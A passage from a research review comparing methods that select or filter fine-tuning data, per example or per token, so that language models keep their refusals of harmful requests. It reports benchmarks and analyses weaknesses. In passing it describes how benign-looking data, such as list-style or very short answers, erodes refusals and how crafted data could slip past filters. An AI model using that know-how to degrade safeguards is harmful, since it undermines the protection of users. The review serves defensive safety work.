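where $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$ are the two averages. A high score means that the example looks more like compliance with a harmful request than like a refusal, even if its content is innocent.

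To check the ranking, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores. Its attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench rose from 3.5 per cent to 39.0 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples and zero after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. LARF therefore ranks harmless examples quite well by how much they weaken the model's safety.

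Removing those examples from a real task helped much less. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of programming, medical questions and mathematics, and removed from each set either the 2,000 that LARF scored highest or 2,000 at random. On programming, removing LARF's selection gave an ASR four to six percentage points lower than random removal did in all three models. But on medical questions and mathematics, the difference was less than one point for the two Llama models. The remaining 8,000 examples can still weaken refusals a little at a time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering alone cannot fully prevent the damage.

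### SEAL: learning which examples to keep

SAFT and LARF score each example before fine-tuning, without checking what training on the selected data would do. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, try to measure that effect directly. They have in mind a company such as OpenAI, which fine-tunes models on customers' data and has safe examples of its own. SEAL gives each task example an adjustable weight and looks for the weights that would produce the safest fine-tuned model:

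$$\min_{\omega}\; \frac{\ell(\theta_\omega; s^1) + \dots + \ell(\theta_\omega; s^M)}{M} \quad\text{where } \theta_\omega \text{ minimises}\quad \sigma_1(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z^1) + \dots + \sigma_N(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z^N)$$

Here $z^1, \dots, z^N$ are the task examples, $s^1, \dots, s^M$ are safe examples from a trusted dataset, and $\ell$ is the loss averaged over the tokens of an answer. Each task example has a number $\omega_i$, and the *softmax* function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

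$$\sigma_i(\omega) = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\omega_j}}$$

The inner problem, on the right, trains the model on the weighted task data. The outer problem, on the left, adjusts the data weights so that the resulting model has a low loss on the safe examples. This is called *bilevel optimisation*.

Solving it literally would mean fine-tuning the model again after every small change to the weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model while it adjusts them:

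1. The main copy $\theta$ takes a step on a safe example and a weighted task example together. The schedule starts with most of the emphasis on the safe example and gradually moves it towards the task.
2. The second copy $\hat\theta$ takes a step on the weighted task example alone.
3. The example's weight changes according to the difference between the two losses:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\bigl(\ell(\theta; z^j) - \ell(\hat\theta; z^j)\bigr)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

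where $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose a task example has a loss of 2.0 in the main copy and 0.5 in the second. The copy that also had to fit the safe data finds this example much harder to learn, which suggests that the two conflict, so SEAL lowers the example's weight. If the losses were 0.6 and 0.7, SEAL would raise it slightly.

After this stage, SEAL ranks the task examples by weight, keeps a chosen share of them, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the aligned model on that share.

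Training a second copy takes a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues mostly used a lighter version. They assume that a large enough model could learn every task example almost perfectly, which would make the second loss close to zero, and leave it out:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\ell(\theta; z^j)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

This saves memory but makes it harder to tell difficult examples from ones that conflict with safety. A difficult mathematics problem might have a loss of 2.0 in both copies. The full version would leave the problem's weight unchanged, while the lighter one would lower it as if the problem conflicted with safety.

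### What SEAL's gains measure

For their main test, Shen and colleagues built a dataset called RedOrca from 90,000 ordinary instructions in SlimOrca, a public collection, and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful answers. The safe dataset was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. SEAL kept 80 per cent of RedOrca.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all of RedOrca. The *win rate* is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the filtered model, so 50 means no difference. The test sets were Anthropic dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH), general instructions from SlimOrca, and the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. DSIR, an older method, selects examples with word patterns similar to the safe dataset's. For plain mixing, they kept all of RedOrca.

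| Method | Llama 3: HH | Llama 3: SlimOrca | Llama 3: HEx-PHI | Merlinite: HH | Merlinite: SlimOrca | Merlinite: HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Plain mixing | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SEAL with plain mixing | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 64.9 |

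The paper's abstract reports win-rate gains over random selection of 8.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.7 per cent for Merlinite-7B. These are percentage points, averaged across three test sets, one of which mainly measures how well the model follows ordinary instructions. On HEx-PHI alone, the gains were 13.0 and 11.5 points. A win rate does not measure how many harmful requests the model still answers, because a slightly less harmful answer can win a comparison.

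The test favoured SEAL in two ways. First, about 80 per cent of RedOrca was harmless, almost exactly the share that SEAL kept, and a company would not normally know this figure in advance. Second, the harmless part of RedOrca came from the same collection as the safe dataset, while the unsafe part came from elsewhere. SEAL could therefore have ranked the examples partly by how much they resembled SlimOrca, without detecting harm. However, SEAL protected against harmful requests better than DSIR, so it must have learned more than differences in vocabulary.

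The amount of data kept matters. Shen and colleagues also trained Merlinite on smaller selections, using weights learned with smaller models. With 80 per cent of the data, SEAL improved the average win rate on HH and HEx-PHI by 16 to 19 points over plain fine-tuning, compared with 5 points for random selection. With 20 per cent, SEAL improved it by about 14 points and random selection by 15. The model takes far fewer training steps with so little data, which may protect it regardless of which examples remain.

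SEAL made little difference on harmless task data. Shen and colleagues used it to select 90 per cent of about 50,000 ordinary instructions for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its average win rate was 1.5 points above that of plain fine-tuning, compared with 0.8 points for random selection, and random selection did slightly better on HEx-PHI. The safe dataset in this test was a cleaned version of Alpaca, a doubtful guide to which examples are safe because Qi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens refusals.

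*Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for this kind of selection. It assumes that some set of model parameters would fit every task example perfectly, but that only some of the examples are compatible with the best fit to the trusted data. The ideal two-level solution then gives all the weight to the compatible examples, whereas mixing in trusted data weights every task example equally. The proof that training can reach this ideal solution covers only a single-layer language model.

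They also point out that SEAL discards a question whenever it rejects the answer. They instead keep the question and have the current model write new answers, much as GR-SAP replaces unsafe answers with safe ones.

### A selector for medical data

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found a weakness in how SEAL ranks examples. When they ran SEAL on RedOrca with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5 per cent of the examples received 42 per cent of the total weight. Many of the others had weights close to zero, so their order meant little. Because SEAL keeps 80 per cent of the data, its cut-off falls among examples whose weights barely differ.

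Their method, S-BDS, adds a penalty on uneven weights to SEAL's objective:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is example $i$'s share of the total weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is lowest when all the shares are equal. With four examples, for instance, it is −1.39 for equal shares and −0.17 if one example has 97 per cent of the weight and the others have 1 per cent each. On RedOrca, the penalty reduced the top 5 per cent's share of the weight from 42 to 13 per cent.

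Shi and colleagues applied S-BDS to real exchanges between patients and doctors on a health website. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they rated only 28 per cent of the original answers as relatively safe for patients. They had the same model rewrite 45,000 answers, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these to form the safe dataset. Each method then selected 80 per cent of a pool containing the other 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 risky originals.

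The safe rate below is the percentage of patient-safety test answers that a language model judged safe. The health score measures the quality of medical answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1: safe rate | Llama 3.1: health score | Qwen3: safe rate | Qwen3: health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.3 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 30.8 |
| Random selection | 62.9 | 14.6 | 81.8 | 31.2 |
| SEAL | 64.7 | 18.9 | 82.6 | 31.3 |
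| S-BDS | 69.3 | 19.0 | 85.6 | 31.8 |

S-BDS was the safest method for both models. But 80 per cent of the pool was again acceptable, and the acceptable answers came from the same rewriting process as the safe dataset. A selector could therefore recognise the style of GPT-5.6 Sol and reject answers written by hurried doctors. The test also covers risks such as overconfident diagnosis and bad medical advice, so it provides little evidence about refusing requests for malware.

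### Scores from gradients

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* presents SQSD, a method that scores each training example by the direction in which it would move the model's weights. The researchers first fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful answers and train another to prefer safe ones. The difference between each copy's weights and the original weights gives a danger direction and a safety direction.

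In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples moved its weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then dropped below 1 even though the weights were by then moving more slowly. This sudden collapse resembles the one that Springer and colleagues' theory predicts.

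SQSD therefore calculates how a single training step on each example would change the weights, and compares that change with the two directions:

$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

where $\Delta W_m(z)$ is the change to weight matrix $m$ and the hats mark directions of length 1. Suppose the danger direction is (1, 0), the safety direction is (0, 1), and an example would move the weights by (3, 1). Scaled to length 1, this movement is about (0.95, 0.32), so the score is 0.63. A movement of (1, 3) would score −0.63. A movement of (30, 10) would also score 0.63, because SQSD ignores the size of the change. The researchers chose this because unscaled scores tended to be higher for examples with short answers, which did not always do more damage.

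In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) select training examples by the size of their gradients, ignoring direction. Their method needs no safety examples. A large gradient means that the aligned model's predictions are far from the training answer. They suggest that many such examples pull the model back towards its behaviour before alignment.

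To test this, they fine-tuned two models on 3,000 Dolly examples chosen in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 2.1 per cent before training. This rose to 18.4 per cent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent with random examples and 5.8 per cent with examples whose gradients were close to the median. The model trained on large-gradient examples was also closer to the version without alignment, with a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the median group.

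During training, the full method discards examples with unusually high or low losses from each batch, then keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest in size to the median. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models in four stages, first on general instructions, then on mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the models' attack success rate (ASR, %) on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

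| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Random selection | KL penalty | Median gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 43.6 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Choosing the smallest gradients was safest, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with median gradients, so Bach and colleagues recommend the median. Results varied widely between stages. For Llama with median gradients, the standard deviation was 17.3 points, almost as large as the average.

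Bach and colleagues argue that the choice of examples matters, not just the size of the training steps, because limiting gradient size lowered the Qwen2.5 model's ASR only to 31.2 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they trained with AdamW, which rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients. Shrinking most gradients by a similar factor would therefore change the steps very little.

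Answer length may also explain some of the results. Bach and colleagues describe the high-gradient examples as mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the aligned model would have written more. But Li and colleagues found that LARF flags long answers, often lists. The 1,000 riskiest Alpaca examples for Llama 3.1 averaged 349 tokens, against 138 for the whole dataset. The two filters would often delete opposite kinds of example, yet both papers report safer models. Comparing examples with answers of the same length would show how much either score reflects safety rather than length.

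### SAFE-DRIFT: selecting data within a budget

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, treat selection as a trade-off between learning a task and changing other behaviour. A developer supplies a large pool of possible training examples, a few high-quality examples of the task, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's answers should stay the same. SAFE-DRIFT first works out the ideal change to the weights, $\Delta\theta$:

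$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g\cdot\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta \le \rho, \quad \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

Here $g$ is the gradient on the task examples, $\rho$ is the budget for unwanted change and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the step. The matrix $F$, called the *Fisher information*, measures how sensitive the model's answers to the reference prompts are to each direction of change. For small steps, the quantity under the budget is approximately the KL divergence between the old and new models on those prompts. When both limits apply, the best direction is

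$$\Delta\theta \propto -(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g$$

where a smaller budget means a smaller $\alpha$. Suppose the task gradient is (3, 1), and the reference answers are sensitive only to the first weight, with a Fisher value of 9. With $\alpha = 1$, the update direction changes from (−3, −1) to (−0.3, −1). For steps of the same length, this cuts the unwanted change by about 91 per cent and the progress on the task by about 42 per cent. SAFE-DRIFT then picks examples from the pool whose combined gradient comes close to this ideal update.

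In one experiment, Jung and colleagues selected 15 per cent of a programming dataset, using a test of stereotypes as the reference. The model's programming score improved about as much as with random selection. Its stereotype score changed by 0.15 points on average, compared with 0.54 for random selection and about 1.0 to 1.2 for three other selection methods. However, the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. On medical questions, SAFE-DRIFT reduced the loss of truthfulness but improved medical accuracy less than any other method.

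These experiments measured bias, truthfulness and general ability instead of refusals. A developer could turn SAFE-DRIFT into a safety filter by using harmful prompts as the reference set, but the results do not show how well that would work. Jung and colleagues warn that an incomplete reference set can make the unwanted change look smaller than it is.

### Why these scores are one-sided

Most of these methods compare changing task data with a fixed safety reference. LARF uses two fixed averages, SQSD two fixed directions and SAFE-DRIFT a fixed set of prompts. In SEAL, the weights of the task examples change throughout the search, but every safe example keeps the same weight, $1/M$. The medical selector does the same. If a developer switches from mathematics to medicine, the new examples will get different scores, but these methods don't select new safety examples to suit the task. This is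 why Chen and colleagues call such filtering one-sided.

SAFT and gradient-size selection are one-sided only in the looser sense that they select task examples but not safety examples. SAFT derives its directions from the task data, and gradient-size selection has no safety reference to keep fixed. All of these methods filter whole examples, while some others filter individual tokens.

A company can prepare a fixed reference set once and reuse it for every customer. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that LARF's effectiveness depends on the quality and composition of its reference set, and the same is true of any filter that compares task data with safety examples.

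## What do filters that look only at the task data miss?

A filter works only if particular examples cause the damage and the filter can identify them by their scores. But some examples with no harmful content weaken refusals as much as harmful ones do. The amount of damage also depends on the model's earlier safety training, which does not appear in the task data.

### Harmless examples that do serious damage

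In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's refusals. They removed examples with malicious prompts or openly harmful content from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the rest by their similarity to a few harmful examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero before fine-tuning. The table shows its ASR (%) after fine-tuning on different selections.

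| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 closest to harmful examples, by internal states | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 closest to harmful examples, by gradients | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Training on the harmless Alpaca examples that most weakened safety did about as much damage as training on 100 openly harmful pairs, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8 per cent.

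Many of the highest-ranked examples asked for lists or calculations. Fine-tuning on 100 randomly picked Alpaca examples of each kind gave an ASR of 39.4 per cent for lists and 56.3 per cent for mathematics. Rewriting the answers in the 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, raised the ASR from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent, although the content hardly changed. He and colleagues suggest that such examples teach the model to begin its answers with something other than a refusal.

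A developer who wants a model to do mathematics cannot filter out all the mathematics problems. Training on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.0 per cent. Training on the 100 problems ranked least harmful gave 19.4 per cent, but the model also seemed to learn less from them. Its accuracy rose from 18.4 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent for the random problems, though accuracy varied by almost as much between runs.

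In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found similar damage from examples they classed as outliers. They scored the harmfulness of the same Llama model's answers from 1 to 5. Training on 100 outliers gave an average score of 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly. Random examples gave 1.13 and 1.21, and openly harmful pairs gave 3.55.

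They also found that fine-tuning on answers of fewer than four tokens damaged safety a lot, probably because these answers consist entirely of the opening words on which refusals depend. The resulting model gave very short answers, which limited both the harm it could do and its usefulness.

Training on 100 hand-picked examples alone does more harm than training on a whole dataset, which dilutes them. Guan and colleagues measured a harmfulness of only 1.38 after training on all of Alpaca, compared with 1.18 before any fine-tuning. Removing the worst examples may also achieve little if the rest still do some damage, as Li and colleagues found when they used LARF to filter medical questions and mathematics.

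### The same data can be riskier for one model than another

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the damage depends on the safety data the developer used to align the model. They trained several versions of Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each task, one version learned from the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task data, another from the 5,000 least similar, and a third from 5,000 random ones. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal states.

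The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning. All the versions had started at about 7 per cent.

| Task data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Alpaca, with safety examples mixed in | 27.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 |
| Conversation summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 100 list questions | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| 100 harmful pairs | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |

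Safety data that resembled the task data usually protected models less, by up to about ten percentage points on the harmless tasks, but the harmful pairs were an exception. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model that learned to refuse from a narrow set of examples loses that behavior more easily when the task data come from the same range.

The amount of safety data mattered at least as much as its similarity. A version trained on all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples gave 32.3 per cent unsafe answers after training on Alpaca, a lower rate than any of the 5,000-example versions, even though its safety data included the most similar examples. In a larger model, with 13 billion weights, similarity made a difference of 10.3 points on conversation summaries. But the larger models trained on similar safety data were already about six points less safe on average before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning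 may not have caused the whole difference.

If these results hold more widely, an example's risk isn't fixed, and a filter can't measure it from the example alone. A company could compare its customers' data with the original safety data, but developers rarely publish their safety data.

The risk may also depend on which examples the model sees together. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 groups of similar examples and drew 100 at random from a group of list questions. These weakened the model's safety more than the 100 that He and colleagues' method had selected individually. Hsiung and colleagues suspect the model adapts too closely to such uniform data. A filter that scores each example separately would not detect this risk.

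### Scoring an answer as it unfolds

Filtering whole examples also means either losing useful text or keeping unsafe text when an answer contains both. An answer can also look safe until one reads the prompt. For example, "two spoonfuls" is harmless in a recipe but not in instructions for poisoning someone.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proposes judging an answer in pieces. A guardrail model, which normally classifies a whole exchange as safe or unsafe, reads the prompt and the first part of the answer. Its scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" give a probability $V$ that the answer is safe so far. The guardrail repeats this as it reads each further chunk of the answer. The loss at each token in a chunk is then

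$$V\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-V)\,\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the aligned model. With $\lambda = 1$ and $V = 0.9$, training puts 90 per cent of the weight on imitating the text and 10 per cent on staying close to the aligned model. With $V = 0.1$, the weights are the other way round. The researchers call the method dynamic safety shaping, or DSS.

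Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was first fine-tuned on openly harmful pairs. The figures are the percentage of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Method | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Limiting changes to the first few tokens | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Deleting examples the guardrail flags | 56.4 | 79.2 |
| DSS | 72.1 | 89.4 |

The model had scored 90.2 on AdvBench before fine-tuning, so DSS preserved almost all of its safety on that test. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 20.41 per cent over deleting flagged examples. The absolute differences were 15.8 and 10.2 percentage points.

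A more realistic test used mathematics data, harmful pairs and safe examples in a ratio of 9 to 1 to 1. The advantage of DSS over deletion shrank to about three points on each safety test, and the two methods were almost equally accurate in mathematics.

DSS helps most when the guardrail makes mistakes. When the researchers replaced a guardrail that missed 3 per cent of the harmful pairs with one that missed 18 per cent, the AdvBench score fell by 22.9 points with deletion but only 3.8 with DSS. Under deletion, a missed example keeps its full weight in training, but DSS can still reduce the weight of its most suspicious parts. People can also craft training data to pass a filter.

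The penalty in DSS lacks PACT's correction for harmful text, so keeping the fine-tuned model close to the aligned model may not always encourage a refusal.

The paper also proves a limit on how harmful the model can become:

$$\text{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \le \text{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta$$

Here $\text{Harm}$ is the probability of a harmful answer, $\varepsilon$ is the KL divergence over whole answers and $\delta$ is the guardrail's worst miss rate. The limit offers little reassurance, because small differences at each token add up over a long answer. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the square root is 1 and the limit allows every answer to be harmful. A standard inequality gives a tighter limit for a model fine-tuned by any method, so the result provides little support for DSS in particular.

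### Removing individual tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, go further and judge each token separately. They first found that fine-tuning shifts a model's predictions towards those of an unsafe model most in the first few tokens of an answer, though some shifts come later. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss made the model safer but worse at following ordinary instructions.

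Their method, TOSS, chooses the tokens to leave out.

1. Train one copy of the aligned model on harmful answers and another on good examples of the task.
2. Give each token in the task data the score

$$S = \log\frac{P_{\text{harmful}}(\text{token})}{P_{\text{task}}(\text{token})}$$

where each $P$ is the probability that one copy gives the token, based on the prompt and the answer so far.

3. Rank all the tokens in the dataset and leave the top 10 per cent out of the loss.

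A token scores about 2.3 if its probability is 0.5 in the harmful copy and 0.05 in the task copy, and zero if the two probabilities are equal. The model still reads the removed tokens as context but does not learn to produce them.

Another version, TOSS-Pro, trains the harmful copy further on the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, then scores the data again.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested both versions on RedOrca, the dataset from the SEAL study, and used the same kind of win rate against plain fine-tuning, where 50 means no difference. Here the HH test covers only safety.

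| Method | Llama 3: HH | Llama 3: HEx-PHI | Llama 3: SlimOrca | Llama 2: HH | Llama 2: HEx-PHI | Llama 2: SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, but the comparison puts SEAL at a disadvantage. According to the paper, every method discarded 10 per cent of the data, while potentially unsafe exchanges made up about 20 per cent of RedOrca, so a filter that deletes whole examples could remove only about half of them. Li, Liu and colleagues report that TOSS also did better at other discard rates. They also found that deleting whole examples by their average TOSS score worked much less well, which is better evidence than the SEAL comparison that judging individual tokens helps.

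TOSS may also have learned to recognise where the text came from, because the training data for its harmful copy and the unsafe part of RedOrca both came from Anthropic's records.

When Li, Liu and colleagues used only harmless data, including examples known to weaken refusals, the advantage of TOSS over SEAL nearly disappeared on one of the two safety tests. On HEx-PHI, the win rate was 55.8 for TOSS and 55.6 for SEAL. The gap was larger on the HH test, at 57.6 for TOSS and 51.8 for SEAL. Scoring tokens, as TOSS does, seems to help most when the data contain harmful text.

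### Scores depend on the model that computes them

Many filters score examples using a single model, but the same examples can increase risk by very different amounts in other models. He et al. chose 100 Alpaca examples using Llama-2-7B-Chat, then trained other models on them. The examples closest in internal states raised the ASR above that of random examples by 58 percentage points for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 31 for Llama-3-8B and 15 for Gemma-7B.

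A score can also fail on a new kind of data. He and colleagues used internal states to rank GSM8K problems by harmfulness. Fine-tuning on the 100 ranked most harmful gave an attack success rate of 18.3 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for the 100 ranked least harmful, so a filter that relied on this ranking would have removed the safer problems.

TOSS depends heavily on its harmful copy. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained this copy of Llama 2 on 500 harmful examples instead of 1,300, the HEx-PHI win rate fell from about 69 to 43.8, worse than plain fine-tuning. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised it to 73.9.

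### DataShield: pooling several models

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, published a method in July 2026 that averages risk scores from three models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. (A different filter, from June, is also called *DataShield* (2026). The paper on it reports that harmless fine-tuning makes models more compliant in general.)

Like LARF, DataShield compares each task example with a model's internal states for known safe and unsafe answers. But instead of averaging each group of states, it keeps the 16 main directions in each. For a task example with internal state $h$, one model's score is

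$$\frac{\lVert U_{\text{unsafe}}^\top h\rVert^2 - \lVert U_{\text{safe}}^\top h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

where the columns of each $U$ are the main directions. Suppose $h$ is (0.8, 0.6), the only unsafe direction is (1, 0) and the only safe direction is (0, 1). The score is then 0.64 − 0.36, or 0.28. If the other two models give scores of 0.10 and −0.05, the pooled score is 0.11. Averaging the scores means that the models' internal states need not be comparable.

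A second version of DataShield scores short segments of an answer and leaves the riskiest ones out of the loss. It divides the text at punctuation and spaces because models split words into tokens differently, so a list of unsafe tokens for one model may not fit another. A model's internal state reflects earlier text, so a harmful phrase can make the harmless words after it look risky. DataShield corrects for this by measuring how much the risk rises within each segment.

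Wu and colleagues used the pooled scores to remove 20 per cent of Alpaca or Dolly, then fine-tuned four models not used in the scoring. The average ASR was 15.1 per cent when they removed whole examples and 14.9 per cent when they removed segments. It was 23.7 per cent for SOT, the best rival filter for whole examples, 43.8 per cent for TOSS and about 48 per cent for plain fine-tuning. DataShield hardly changed the models' performance on ordinary instructions.

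For Dolly, Wu and colleagues also computed each rival method's scores with the model they were about to fine-tune. The figures below are ASRs (%), averaged here over the four models and two sets of harmful requests.

| Filter | Scored with its default model | Scored with the model being fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| He and colleagues' gradient ranking | 30.1 | 24.1 |
| LARF | 26.0 | 21.9 |
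| SOT | 24.6 | 20.4 |
| TOSS | 44.9 | 25.4 |
| DataShield, whole examples | 14.2 | – |
| DataShield, segments | 15.6 | – |

Every rival method did better on average with scores from the model being fine-tuned, and TOSS improved most. But SEAL, LARF and the gradient ranking all worked better on Gemma-3-12B with their default scores.

DataShield did best even though it never used the models being fine-tuned, but it's unclear how much of its advantage comes from pooling several scoring models. Wu and colleagues found that using more scoring models generally lowered the ASR, with little gain beyond three. The ASR was much higher when they replaced DataShield's 16 directions with simple averages. But the whole-example figures for that test are identical to LARF's in their main comparison. If they come from the same runs, the test changed the number of scoring models as well as the kind of score.

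### Filtering does not restore refusals

Deleting risky examples makes fine-tuning less likely to weaken a model's refusals, but the task loss still doesn't directly train the model to keep refusing. Refusals weakened even after fine-tuning on the GSM8K problems that He and colleagues' gradient method ranked as safest.

Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data can reduce unsafe answers more than filtering that data. Hsiung and colleagues took a model that had been safety-trained on 5,000 random examples and fine-tuned it on conversation summaries, after which 36.7 per cent of its answers were unsafe. When safety examples made up 3 per cent of the fine-tuning data, 3.3 per cent were unsafe, less than the 6.7 per cent before fine-tuning.

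In the *Shape it Up!* test with mathematics, harmful pairs and safe examples, SEAL used the safe examples only to decide what to delete, and 13.0 per cent of the model's answers to HEx-PHI were safe. Plain mixing deleted nothing but trained on the safe examples, and 73.9 per cent of the model's answers were safe. SEAL deleted 20 per cent of the customer's data, and only 10 per cent of that data was harmful, so it could have removed every harmful pair. Its poor result therefore reflects poor selection as well as the limits of filtering. But training on safe examples can partly make up for harmful ones that remain, which filtering alone cannot do.

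Task data alone can occasionally strengthen refusals, as the Alpaca examples with the lowest LARF scores did, but a developer cannot count on a real task having enough such examples.

### The cost of deleting useful data

Filters can also remove what the model needs to learn. Li, Liu and colleagues tested a version of TOSS that used only the harmful copy to score tokens. This version made the model safer but much worse at following ordinary instructions, because it discarded tokens that were useful for the task. With the full method, discarding a few tokens improved task performance, but discarding too many reduced it.

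This problem could be worse in sensitive fields, though Wu and colleagues used only general instructions and leave legal, medical and financial uses to future work. A company that trains a model to find security flaws needs examples that explain how attacks work, and a hospital may need examples about lethal doses. Such answers resemble compliance with a harmful request, so they would probably get high risk scores. A filter that always removes the 20 per cent of examples with the highest scores would then delete some of the most useful ones, even if none were inappropriate.

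Scoring smaller pieces of text may not solve this. In an answer about a security flaw, the sentence that explains the flaw may be both the riskiest and the most useful.

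## Does it help to choose the safety examples to suit the task?

Filtering usually changes only the task examples, but a developer could choose the safety examples just as carefully. Several studies find that some safety examples protect a model much better than others, though they disagree about what makes an example useful and whether that depends on the task.

### Spreading refusals across kinds of harm

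In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) proposed *behaviour-aware sampling*, which chooses safety examples before training starts. They took about 2,500 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' study and used a language model to label each by kind of harm. A classifier then sorted the examples by behaviour, because a safe answer to a harmful request may refuse it or respond in some harmless way. In a trial with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests protected the model best, so the method picks only refusals, in equal numbers from each kind of harm.

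Pham and colleagues added the chosen safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained a Llama 2 model on the combined data. The harm score below runs from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate (ASR) covers disguised harmful requests.

| Safety examples added | Harm score: random | Harm score: selected | ASR (%): random | ASR (%): selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
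| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The harm score without safety examples was 2.37. With 150 examples, balancing the kinds of harm without requiring refusals gave an attack success rate of 23.4 per cent, so both parts of the method helped. But random selection would have needed only about 50 more examples to match the 150 selected ones. With 500 or more examples, the difference between selected and random examples was within the margin of error.

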